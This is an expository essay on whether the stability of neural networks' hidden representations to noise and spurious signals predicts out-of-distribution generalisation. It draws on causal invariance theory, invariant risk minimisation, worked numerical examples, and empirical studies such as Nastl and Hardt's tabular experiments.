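# Robustness of hidden representations to noise and unstable signals as a predictor of generalisation under causal structure

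## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The lists between the input and the answer are the network's hidden representations. Some machine-learning researchers think they can predict how well a network will generalise, meaning how well it will do on new data, from how steady these representations are. They expect a network to keep working in new conditions if its representations barely change when noise or a misleading cue in the input changes. They reason that causal relationships are more likely than accidental correlations to persist when conditions change. Such a prediction would be useful because the people who train a network rarely have data from all the places where others will use it.

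### Two accurate networks

A case from materials science shows why accuracy alone can be a poor predictor of generalisation. The titanium alloy Ti–6Al–4V contains two kinds of crystal, the alpha and beta phases, and the task is to estimate the proportion of each from an X-ray diffraction pattern. Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of their planes of atoms, and a detector records these Bragg reflections as spots, rings or peaks. Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPEAR* that the positions of the peaks give the spacing, their widths reflect disorder, and their relative intensities depend on how the atoms are arranged within the crystal's repeating unit. Two phases with different structures produce different sets of reflections, so the relative strength of the sets indicates the proportion of each phase.

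In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a comparison of two networks for this task in *Communications Materials*. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*, one network, IE, had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The other, ISE, had also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. (Yue, Mehdi and colleagues had earlier simulated patterns for the same alloy in *Exploring 2D X-Ray Diffraction Phase Fraction Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*.) The researchers then fine-tuned both networks by training them further on just 250 experimental patterns. Both did well in conventional tests, but they differed when the researchers tested robustness and drew attention maps, which show the regions that most influence a network's output. IE was using background textures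 and pixel noise, while ISE was using the Bragg reflections.

There are good grounds to prefer ISE, although the test scores alone give little reason to. Background texture depends on things like the detector and the exposure, which change from one laboratory to the next, while the crystal structure of the alloy does not depend on them. This is an inference from how instruments work. Radar Digital gives no accuracy figures and describes no trial of the two networks at a second laboratory. The case is evidence that networks with similar scores can use different methods, but it does not show how much accuracy IE would lose elsewhere.

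Attention maps also need careful reading. They show where a network is sensitive, but someone who knows the physics still has to work out what is there. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) trained networks to tell two nickel compounds apart from electron diffraction patterns, then applied GradCAM, which marks the image regions responsible for a prediction. For one prediction, GradCAM marked an area that closely surrounded a diffraction spot without overlapping it, which a reader could easily take for empty background. Overlaying the two compounds' patterns, with every spot at equal brightness, showed that the area contained spots in both patterns.

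### Hidden representations

The input is $x$, and the hidden representation $h = \phi(x)$ is the vector of activations that the network computes at a chosen inner layer. The remaining layers compute the answer, $\hat{y} = g(h)$. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels is a vector of 10,000 numbers, while $h$ might have 512. Nobody assigns a meaning to those 512 numbers in advance. Training adjusts $\phi$ and $g$ together until the answers fit the labels, the correct answers attached to the training examples.

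One reason to examine $h$ as well as the answer is that $h$ can move a lot without changing the answer. A classifier that outputs "alpha" for a pattern may still output "alpha" after someone changes the background, even though $h$ has moved most of the way towards the region where the output flips. The next change might then flip it. But $h$ may also move a lot in a direction that $g$ ignores, which doesn't affect the answer. Requiring $h$ to stay steady is therefore stricter than requiring the answer to stay steady, and a network can fail the stricter requirement and still perform well.

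Suppose $x'$ is the pattern $x$ with only its background changed. The representation is invariant to that change if $\phi(x') = \phi(x)$ exactly for every input. It is robust to the change if the distance $\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert$ is small relative to how much $h$ varies from one input to another. The comparison is needed because dividing every number in $h$ by 100 and having the next layer multiply by 100 would shrink every distance a hundredfold without changing the network's answers. The claim makes sense only for networks that also predict the label, since a network that maps all inputs to the same $h$ is invariant but useless.

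### Environments, causes and interventions

In-distribution accuracy is a network's accuracy on new data from the same source as its training data. If the Case Western group had held back 50 of its 250 patterns for testing, it would have measured in-distribution accuracy. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different source. Testing on patterns from another laboratory with a different detector would have measured OOD accuracy.

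Data can differ from the training data in many ways, and no network does well on every possible source, so a claim about OOD accuracy should specify which environments it covers. An environment is a setting in which people collect data, such as one hospital, one camera or one diffraction instrument. Each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P_e(x, y)$ of inputs and labels.

Causal graphs are a way to write down which relationships stay the same from one environment to another. A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the alloy, arrows run from the phase proportions to the Bragg reflections and from the reflections to the recorded image. Arrows also run from the detector settings to the background texture and from the texture to the image. Suppose a technician measured the beta-rich samples on Monday and the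 others on Friday, after someone had adjusted the detector. In that data, the background texture would predict the phase proportions very well, although neither causes the other.

An intervention sets one variable by hand and leaves the other mechanisms working as before. If the technician uses the Friday settings on Monday's samples, the background changes but the proportion of beta phase doesn't change, although the correlation in the old data would have suggested that it does. Passive observation often can't distinguish a causal link from a correlation like this. Raghavan and colleagues describe the same problem in the physical signal. When composition varies across a library of samples, many peaks shift together, and it becomes hard to isolate the one that drives a change in some property.

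They dealt with this partly by building artificial spectra from bell-shaped peaks and making the height of one peak the quantity to predict, so they knew which part of the spectrum was relevant. They then compared two versions of one network that differed only in how training shaped its attention, the set of weights it gives to different positions in the spectrum. Standard attention tends to settle on the tallest peaks. When training used a parameter that controlled how concentrated the weights were and a penalty on abrupt jumps between neighbouring positions, the weights lined up with the causal peak and predictive accuracy held up. This is a second case in which models with similar accuracy relied on different parts of the input, here with the relevant part known.

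Raghavan and colleagues treat attention as a measure of "predictive sensitivity rather than causal effect", and the distinction applies well beyond their method. An experimenter can find out what makes a network's answer change by editing its inputs. But probing the network can't show which part of the input has a lasting causal connection to the label, because that is a fact about the world and the network may be wrong about it.

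### Noise, unstable signals and stable signals

An input can contain noise, unstable signals and stable signals, which people often group together under words like "noise" or "irrelevant detail". Noise, in the strict sense, is random variation that carries no information about the label. An unstable signal, also called a spurious signal or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data, but its relationship to the label can change or disappear in other environments. A stable signal keeps the same relationship to the label across all the environments of interest.

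Suppose a task has two equally common labels. The stable signal indicates the correct label 85% of the time in every environment. The unstable signal does so 95% of the time in the training environment but 20% of the time at a second site, and noise does so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A network that relies on just one of the signals will be as accurate as that signal in each environment. Ordinary training tends to favour the unstable signal because it rewards only accuracy on the training data. Noise doesn't help either network predict the label, though it can obscure the signals they use. A network may also be barely affected by added random noise and still rely on the unstable signal, so tests with noise and tests with signals measure different things.

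The diffraction case illustrates the confusion over the word "noise". IE did well in conventional tests while relying on pixel noise and background texture. Those pixels could not have supported good predictions on patterns outside the training set if they had carried no information about the phases, so some part of them must have varied with the phase proportions in that data, perhaps through an accident of how the group collected it. By the strict definitions, IE was following an unstable signal, or at least one that physicists have reason to expect is unstable.

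That last qualification matters because stability is relative to a set of environments. If every future pattern came from the same instrument under the same routine, the background could keep predicting the phases indefinitely. Some of the signal between the peaks can also come from the crystal itself. Raghavan and colleagues list diffuse scattering, a faint spread of X-rays away from the sharp reflections, as a possible sign of local disorder in a crystal, which is relevant to some properties. Calling part of the input unstable is therefore a judgement about the world and the intended use, and someone has to make it before any measurement of robustness is very informative.

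### A weak and a strong version

The weak version of the claim is that, across a collection of networks, those whose hidden representations score higher on robustness tend to be more accurate in some new environment. It doesn't include an explanation for this pattern, and a few exceptions don't refute it.

If the scores and OOD accuracy showed no correlation, or a negative one, across a varied collection of networks, that would count against the weak version for the environments in question. The correlation might also exist across the whole collection but disappear among networks with equal in-distribution accuracy. The weak version would then be true but of little use, since in-distribution accuracy is easier to measure and already provides the same information. The comparison of IE and ISE is interesting here because the two had similar test scores, but one pair of networks cannot establish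 a tendency.

The strong version adds that robustness and OOD accuracy go together because the network has learned the causal relationship between the label and the stable signal. This requires the network's answer to depend on the stable signal, through a mechanism that persists, and to depend little on anything else. The network doesn't need to contain anything like a causal graph. It can also rely on the right relationship while predicting a cause from its effect, as in diffraction, where the phases cause the pattern and the network predicts the phases from it. The argument that such reliance should carry over to new environments is formal and has its own conditions.

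A correlation does not establish the strong version, because robustness and accuracy may have a common cause. More training data, a larger network or a better starting point could improve both. Evidence for the causal explanation has to come from interventions. Editing only the stable signal should change $h$ and the answer in the appropriate way, while editing only the unstable signal should barely change either. If a training method makes $h$ more robust to the unstable signal while keeping the stable signal readable from $h$, OOD accuracy should improve in environments where the unstable signal breaks.

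It would count against the strong version if such training increased robustness but not OOD accuracy. It would also count against it if networks with steady representations and good OOD scores turned out to be following some other shortcut that still held in the test environments. This second possibility is hard to rule out, because a researcher can edit only the signals that someone has thought of. Evidence against the weak version also damages the strong one, because the strong version explains the correlation that the weak version claims exists. The weak version could still hold if the strong one failed, since steady representations could predict generalisation for reasons unrelated to causes.

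### What the score is supposed to predict

A proxy is a quantity that researchers measure in place of one they cannot currently measure. A robustness score is a proxy for "generalisation", a loose term that researchers use for at least three different quantities.

The oldest usage refers to the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training examples and its accuracy on fresh examples from the same source. A large gap is a sign that the network has fitted peculiarities of individual examples. Accuracy under a shift is the OOD accuracy discussed above, and it can rank networks the other way round, as two imaginary networks show:

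| | Training accuracy | Fresh data, same source | Gap | Data from a second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 99% | 90% | 9 points | 86% |
| Network B | 91% | 90% | 1 point | 58% |

B generalises better as measured by the gap, but A is ahead by 28 points at the second site. B has memorised almost nothing, but it has learned a shortcut that is present in all the data from the first source, so fresh data from that source cannot reveal it. A robustness score that predicted the gap perfectly would therefore mislead anyone who used it to choose a network for the second site. Both the weak and strong versions of the claim are about accuracy under a shift.

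A single score for the whole network cannot show whether a particular answer is correct. Network A is wrong about 14 of every 100 inputs at the second site, and picking out those 14 requires a quantity that varies from input to input, such as how far $h$ moves when that particular input changes slightly. Even a good quantity of this kind may miss errors that come from the input itself. The networks in *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* identified the compound correctly for the vast majority of crystal orientations. To understand the few hard cases, the researchers compared two orientations, one of each compound, that give similar patterns, with seven bright central spots in exactly the same places. A network could use the physically right part of such a pattern, have a perfectly steady representation of it, and still name the wrong compound.

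## Why a causal structure would make stable representations generalise

Arjovsky (2019) points out in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that OOD generalisation is unsolvable without assumptions about the task, because the test data might be unrelated to the training data. The causal argument assumes that a change of environment alters only some of the mechanisms that produce the data. If the mechanism that produces the label does not change, a predictor based on it should keep working.

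### From mechanisms to representations

Suppose the rainfall in a farming district affects its grain harvest, and the harvest affects how much grain arrives at the local mill. Someone who wants to estimate the harvest could use the rainfall, the mill's intake or both. Then the mill starts buying grain from all over the country. Its intake is now a poor guide to the local harvest, but rainfall still affects the crops in the same way. A formula based on rainfall alone is therefore as accurate as before, while one that uses the intake gets worse.

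A model that predicts a variable from its direct causes stays valid under interventions on any of the other variables. Bing, Hochsprung and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, credit Haavelmo (1944) with first formalising this principle in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) write in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that a causal model will in general predict as well after an intervention as before it, while a non-causal model can be very wrong.

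Applying this to a neural network takes two more steps. Write the input as $x = (s, u)$, where $s$ is the stable signal and $u$ is the unstable one, and suppose that the hidden representation ignores $u$, so that $\phi(s, u) = \phi(s, u')$ for any two values $u$ and $u'$. Then

$$g(\phi(s, u)) = g(\phi(s, u'))$$

whatever the later layers $g$ compute. If every path from the input to the answer runs through the chosen layer, nothing after that layer can respond to a change that the layer itself did not register.

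The second step concerns the error. Since the answer now depends only on $s$, the network's average error in environment $e$ depends only on how $s$ and the label $y$ occur together there, which is

$$P_e(s, y) = P_e(s)\,P_e(y \mid s).$$

If $s$ is stable, $P_e(y \mid s)$ is the same in every environment, and so is the expected error for any given value of $s$. The average error can change only if some values of $s$ are more common in one environment than in another.

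This reasoning is exact for a representation that doesn't move at all. If $h$ moves a little, the answer may also move, by an amount that depends on $g$. If the later layers magnify distances by at most a factor of $L$, a movement of size $d$ in $h$ changes the answer by at most $Ld$. A small movement in $h$ therefore ensures a small change in the answer only if $L$ is modest, and we can't determine $L$ by measuring $h$ alone.

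### The harvest in numbers

Let $X_1$ be the rainfall, $Y$ the harvest and $X_2$ the mill's intake, each measured as a difference from its average. Rainfall has variance 1, and

$$Y = X_1 + N_1, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent noise terms of variance 1. Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear formula, chooses the weights $a$ and $b$ that give $aX_1 + bX_2$ the smallest average squared error. At the minimum, the error is uncorrelated with both inputs. Since $X_2 = X_1 + N_1 + N_2$ has variance 3, its covariance with $X_1$ is 1 and its covariance with $Y$ is 2, this gives two equations:

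$$a + b = 1, \qquad a + 3b = 2.$$

The solution is $a = b = \tfrac12$. The error that remains is

$$Y - \tfrac12 X_1 - \tfrac12 X_2 = \tfrac12(N_1 - N_2),$$

which has variance $\tfrac14(1 + 1) = 0.5$. With rainfall alone, the best weight is 1, the error is $N_1$ and its variance is 1.0. On the training data, ignoring the mill doubles the error, so ordinary training will use the mill.

Now let the mill buy nationally, so that $X_2$ becomes independent noise $M$ with variance 10. The formula with both inputs has the error

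$$Y - \tfrac12 X_1 - \tfrac12 M = \tfrac12 X_1 + N_1 - \tfrac12 M,$$

with variance $0.25 + 1 + 2.5 = 3.75$. The rainfall formula still has an error of 1.0. Most of the damage comes from the large swings in $M$, but the two-input formula would lose even if $M$ were perfectly constant. Its error would then be 1.25, because it gives rainfall only half the weight that it should.

### Invariant predictors

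The example suggests a test that uses labels from several environments. An invariant predictor consists of a representation $\phi$ and a final classifier $g$ such that, with $\phi$ held fixed, the same $g$ is the best possible choice in every environment:

$$g \in \arg\min_{g'} R_e(g' \circ \phi) \quad \text{for every } e,$$

where $R_e$ is the average error in environment $e$. Arjovsky and three co-authors based a training method on this condition, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). In the harvest example the final classifier is just a set of weights, and the test is whether the best weights stay the same when the mill changes its buying:

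| Representation | Best weights, local mill | Best weights, national mill | Error, local mill | Error of the old weights, national mill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall and intake | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 3.75 |
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intake | ⅔ | 0 | 0.67 | 6.44 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Rainfall passes the test, and so does the constant, although it is useless for prediction. A representation can also pass while varying a great deal. If $h$ consisted of the rainfall and a random number, the best weights would be 1 and 0 everywhere, even though the random number would keep changing $h$. Steadiness is therefore a separate property from supporting an invariant predictor. One can measure steadiness by editing inputs, without labels, but whether $h$ supports an invariant predictor depends on how $h$ relates to the label in different places. A steady $h$ supports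 an invariant predictor if the signal it still responds to is stable.

Peters and colleagues also reasoned in the opposite direction, from invariance to causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), keeps every set of inputs whose relationship to the label is the same in all the available environments, then reports the inputs common to all these sets. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that under certain conditions the reported inputs must be direct causes of the label.

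With only the two environments in the table, ICP would identify no causes. Rainfall passes the test, but so does the empty set, because the harvest varies in the same way in both environments. These two sets have no input in common, so ICP returns nothing. If a third environment had more variable rain, with variance 4, the variance of the harvest would rise from 2 to 5. That would rule out the empty set, and ICP would correctly return rainfall. Kostin and colleagues note that in practice the returned set is often empty or very small, either because the environments are not diverse enough or because a hidden variable affects the label.

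### A guarantee about the worst case

Bing and colleagues proved a precise version of the claim that causal predictors are robust. Suppose $Y = f(Z) + \varepsilon$, where $Z$ contains the causes of $Y$ and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise, and compare $f$ with some other predictor $\tilde f$. The two must differ for at least one value $a$. An intervention can set $Z$ to $a$, and the expected squared error of $\tilde f$ is then

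$$(f(a) - \tilde f(a))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon),$$

while the error of $f$ is $\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$ under every intervention. So $f$ is the only predictor with the smallest possible worst-case error, when the possible environments include interventions of any strength on everything except $Y$.

The qualifier "worst-case" is important because the environments people meet in practice may be much milder. Suppose the mill keeps buying local grain but weighs it less carefully, so that the variance of $N_2$ rises from 1 to $v$. The error of the two-input formula becomes $\tfrac14(1 + v)$, which stays below the rainfall formula's 1.0 until $v$ reaches 3, so ignoring the unstable signal reduces the error only if its noise variance more than triples.

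### Where the argument can fail

The guarantee no longer holds if the shift changes how the label arises. Suppose farmers in a new district irrigate their fields, so the harvest no longer depends on rain but still has a variance of 2. The rainfall formula now has an error of 3.0, which is worse than always guessing the average. The two-input formula has an error of 1.0. The formula based on intake alone keeps its error of 0.67, so intake, which is an effect of the harvest, is now a more reliable signal than rain, which used to be a cause of it.

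Even when the label's mechanism is intact, some of the stable signals may be effects of the label. Kostin and colleagues describe a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. If the new patients have a different skin tone, one symptom may look different while the other stays the same. The two causes form an invariant set, but adding the unchanged symptom gives a larger one that may predict better. If no hidden variables affect both the inputs and the label, the best invariant set leaves out only the effects whose mechanisms have shifted and anything downstream of them. A network for X-ray diffraction receives only effects of the crystal phases, so a rule of using only direct causes would leave it with no usable inputs.

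When a feature is an effect of the label, the probability of the label given that feature can change between environments even if the mechanism producing the feature does not. For example, a disease may cause a symptom equally often everywhere, but a patient with the symptom is less likely to have the disease where the disease is rare. What a representation should ignore therefore depends on the causal graph.

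A third difficulty is that even a network that ignores every unstable signal can be wrong when stable inputs take values that never occurred in training. The relationship between $s$ and $y$ still holds for those values, but the network was not trained to match it there. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network computes a straight-line function in each region of its input space, so beyond the training data it continues the outermost line. In one of the paper's experiments, a network of ten units trained on the curve $x^2$ between −1 and 4 had a largest error of 0.27 in that range. At $x = 10$ the true value is 100, but a straight line that leaves the curve at $x = 4$ with the curve's own slope of 8 would reach only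 64.

Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. This is a much stronger requirement than invariance. It is probably stronger than useful accuracy requires, because a classifier only has to put each input on the right side of a boundary, and Rocha and colleagues distinguish exactness from accuracy. The requirement is also not an obstacle when the mechanism is linear, as in the harvest example, because ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions correctly if their training data are varied enough. Still, invariance to $u$ does not guarantee that a model will generalise to new values of $s$.

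Even a network that meets the worst-case standard doesn't have to represent the causal variables separately. Bing and colleagues consider causes $Z$ that a researcher can observe only through some transformation, such as the pixels of an image. A network could recover $Z$ and apply $f$ to it. It could also recover $\Psi(Z)$, for any invertible $\Psi$, and apply $f \circ \Psi^{-1}$, which gives the same answers. If rain and temperature both affect the harvest, $h$ might hold their sum and their difference. Bing and colleagues proved that assuming a linear $f$ doesn't solve the problem, since it restricts $\Psi$ in only one direction.

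They add that this is no obstacle if the aim is just robust prediction. It does matter for anyone who measures $h$, because a transformation $\Psi$ can stretch some directions and shrink others. Two networks that always give the same answers can therefore have representations that move by different amounts. A steady representation is also no evidence that its individual numbers correspond to causes.

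### Does robustness require a causal model?

The argument so far runs from causal structure to good generalisation, but Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result in the other direction in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the environment and the decision. In a prediction task, the decision is the predicted label, and the utility is high when the prediction is good. Someone then intervenes on the environment. The agent knows what has changed and chooses a policy, which is a rule for turning observations into decisions. Its regret is the best achievable expected utility minus its own expected utility.

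The interventions in the theorem are local, meaning that each one changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as adding 5 to it, regardless of the other variables. If the agent's policy is optimal under every such intervention and every random mixture of them, for almost all tasks of this type one can reconstruct the causal graph, and all its probabilities, for everything that influences the utility. The proof varies the mixture of interventions and works out the probabilities from the points where the agent's best decision switches. If the agent has a small regret instead of none, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

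An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition that to keep utility high under all sorts of disturbances, an agent must account for how the utility depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on back through the graph. Richens and Everitt's own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

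The original theorem covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed that restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. A more serious limitation in practice is that the agent must handle so many disturbances, including local interventions on every variable in the environment. A network that does well at three new hospitals has handled far fewer. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph.

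The result gives less support to the claim about steady representations than the paper's title might suggest. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions adapts its policy to each shift, and the theorem assumes that some shifts change which policy is best. The rainfall formula never adapts. It is robust because it leaves out the mill, and its user needs no model of how mills buy grain. The theorem also doesn't establish where the causal model is. The agent has "learned" the model in the sense that an outsider could work it out from the agent's policies. This doesn't require any recognisable structure in $h$.

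### Sixteen tests on real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) investigated whether the theory's assumptions hold often enough to be useful. They took 16 tabular classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with natural environments such as different groups of patients. Using published studies and expert advice, they sorted each table's columns, or features, by their relationship to the label. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. A wider set, the arguably causal features, also included those that plausibly affect the label or that both affect it and are affected by it.

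The diabetes data had 25 features. Four were causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 were arguably causal, including obesity and diet. Another six, such as high blood pressure, were anti-causal, meaning diabetes affects them. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models on various sets of features, selected the best ones using in-distribution data, and tested them in the held-out environments.

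Models with all the features had the best accuracy in and out of distribution in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. Models with the arguably causal features likewise beat those with only causal features in all 16. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. Models with all the features also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models in a new environment in seven tasks. The causal models had the advantage on this measure only in predicting hospital mortality, where they predicted the majority label. Adding anti-causal features improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks that had them.

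In the eight tasks with enough training environments, IRM and four related training methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The researchers applied ICP to six tasks, and it identified causes in only one. They also trained 468,000 further models to check whether a few misclassified features could explain the results. The only notable exception was predicting whether students answer questions correctly, where some smaller sets of features beat the full set. All of those sets left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

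These experiments challenge the assumption that non-causal signals are usually the ones that become unreliable. They don't directly test whether stable representations generalise, because they compared lists of input columns and did not measure hidden representations. Nastl and Hardt say their findings don't contradict the theory, but its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They also point out that social scientists rarely expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California.

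### Why the causal features lost

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, using plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix. In the three tasks where causal features had done worst relative to all features, many of the features classed as causal had the least stable relationships to the label, while many non-causal features had hardly shifted. In the income task, for instance, place of birth and race were classed as causes but had large shifts. Either the classifications were wrong or unmeasured variables were interfering. On this account, the experiments never met the conditions of the causal argument. That seems right, but it is also a practical problem for the argument, because a careful attempt to choose causal features from expert knowledge produced unstable ones.

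Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a causal predictor can perform better. They generated labels from $y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$, where $x$ is the causal feature and $\mathbf{r}$ is a group of non-causal ones. They trained with $s = 1$ and tested with either $s = 1$ or $s = -1$. Using $x$ alone was worse than using all the features when $s$ stayed the same, but better when it flipped. This is an odd test of causality, because $\mathbf{r}$ appears in the equation that generates $y$ and so behaves like a cause whose effect reverses when $s$ flips. The simulation shows that dropping an unstable input helps, whether or not that input is a cause.

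*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific explanation based on hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that affect both the inputs and the label. A state's economic policies, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When such a variable differs between environments, the relationship between the recorded causes and the label changes, even though every underlying mechanism is the same. In one of the paper's simulations, $Y$ rises with $X$ inside each environment but falls with $X$ in a model fitted to the pooled data. A feature that does not cause the label can then improve predictions by carrying information about the hidden variable.

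The accuracy figures of Reddy and colleagues, averaged over eight datasets, suggest that part of the explanation is simply that the strict list of causal features left out real causes. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, had an OOD accuracy of 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. For an ordinary neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Nearly all the improvement came from adding features that plausibly are causes, and the non-causal features added little, so the omission seems to be the main reason the strict list did badly.

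Their direct evidence of confounding is weaker. They estimated how much information the environment carries about the inputs and the label in two ways, which should give the same total. The first starts with the inputs and adds what the label contributes, and the second starts with the label and adds what the inputs contribute. For hospital readmission, the first total is 2.13 and the second is 0.18, so at least one must be badly off. Hidden confounding remains a plausible explanation, but these estimates can't show how much of it there is.

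Some later results favour causal methods. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds new features from existing columns. Under artificial shifts that left the causal mechanisms intact, the system's drop in performance was between a quarter and a third of the drop for the strongest correlation-based systems. On census data from different states and years, where nobody had controlled the shifts, it kept between 91.4% and 95.2% of its original performance. The census result is more informative, because the artificial shifts satisfy the theory's main assumption by design. But the share of performance kept is a poor measure on its own, since a model that always predicts the majority label may keep nearly all of its modest accuracy. *CAFE* also uses the causal graph as a guide and doesn't restrict the model to direct causes, so its success is compatible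 with Nastl and Hardt's findings.

Kostin and colleagues asked how much causal knowledge helps when a few labelled examples from the new environment are available. They studied linear models trained on different sets of inputs, each of which might be invariant, and used the new examples to choose among the models. With $k$ models and $n$ new examples, the choice can be reliable if the best model's error is lower than the others' by more than roughly $(\log k)/n$, provided that the original training set is large and the inputs haven't shifted too far. No algorithm can reliably exploit a smaller gap. The number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the gap, and large shifts tend to produce large gaps. When the mill starts buying nationally, the errors of the rainfall and two-input formulas differ by 2.75, and a handful of local harvests might be enough to show which is better. If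 careless weighing raises the variance of $N_2$ to only 2.6, the errors differ by 0.1, and the choice would take about 27 times as many harvests.

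## Deciding which changes a representation should ignore

Nastl and Hardt could sort their inputs by hand because each column in a table had a name, such as education or blood pressure. Photographs and sentences have no named columns, so before researchers measure how stable a hidden representation is, they have to identify the signals the network should ignore and work out how each came to predict the label.

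### From the history of the data to a causal graph

One way to list candidate changes is to trace how an input becomes a training example. For a photograph, the scene contributes a background, lighting and a viewpoint. The camera contributes its lens, sensor and settings, and later processing adds compression and resizing. People then choose which photographs to keep and how to label them. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) lists twelve signals from the camera and processing stages alone, including the manufacturer, focal length, amount of sharpening and strength of JPEG compression.

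Counting how often each value of a candidate variable occurs with each label shows whether the variable predicts the label in the training data. The causal graph is needed to determine why the two are associated, and therefore whether the variable might stop predicting the label in other data.

The graph needs an arrow between the input and the label, and its direction depends on how people produced the data. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, contrast two tasks. In one, a network predicts whether readers voted a product review helpful from its text. Readers vote after reading, so the text affects the label. In the other, it predicts a film review's star rating from its text. The reviewer writes the text to explain the rating, so the label affects the text. The arrow can also differ between data sets that look the same. In MNLI,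 a collection of sentence pairs, annotators received a label such as "contradiction" and wrote a second sentence to fit it. If they had labelled existing pairs, the arrow would point the other way.

The graph must also show why the signal and the label are associated. They may have a common cause. For example, book reviewers may be more cheerful than clothing reviewers, and people who buy books may also be readier to vote a review helpful, so a cheerful tone predicts helpfulness. The association may also come from selection. If a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many while most romantic comedies do, horror will predict a high rating in the data, whatever the quality of horror films in general. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma add the case in which the label itself affects the signal in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary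 for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022). They show that data alone generally can't distinguish these three explanations, so someone who knows how the data arose has to choose.

### Two independence conditions

Let $u$ be the unstable signal, and let $x(u)$ be the input as it would have been had the signal taken the value $u$ with nothing else changed. Invariance to the signal then means that $\phi(x(u)) = \phi(x(u'))$ for any values $u$ and $u'$. Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so we cannot check this equation directly. Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that an invariant network must satisfy and that we can test on ordinary data. They stated these conditions for the network's outputs, but the reasoning also applies to $h$, since it requires only a quantity that does not depend on anything $u$ affects.

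| Direction | Why the signal predicts the label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The label affects the input | Common cause or selection | $h \perp u \mid y$ |
| The input affects the label | Common cause | $h \perp u$ |
| The input affects the label | Selection | $h \perp u \mid y$ |

The condition $h \perp u$ means that $h$ is independent of the signal $u$, so $h$ has the same distribution whatever the value of $u$. The condition $h \perp u \mid y$ requires this only among inputs with the same label. The last row also assumes that, given $u$ and the rest of the input, the parts of the input that $u$ affects provide no further information about the label.

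The alloy task from the first section belongs in the first row, because the crystal phases produce the diffraction pattern. If the beta-rich samples mostly have bright backgrounds, a network that uses only the Bragg reflections will still have different representations for bright and dark images, because the samples differ in their proportion of beta phase. Comparing samples with the same proportion removes that difference.

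### A good model that fails the wrong test

A medical data set shows how much the choice of condition matters. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a network has to classify as primordial or growing. The correct criterion is the number of layers of cells around the follicle. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, but size is not a valid criterion. Now imagine a model that counts the layers and is always right:

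| | Small follicles | Large follicles |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |
| Share the model calls "growing" | 13% | 75% |

This model looks badly biased under the outright test because it labels large follicles "growing" almost six times as often as small ones. The same-label test correctly finds no bias, since the model labels every growing follicle "growing" and no primordial ones, regardless of size. To pass the outright test, a model would have to label the same share of small and large follicles "growing". The most accurate way to do this is to label 13% of each group "growing", which would misclassify about 379 of the large growing follicles and limit accuracy to 75%.

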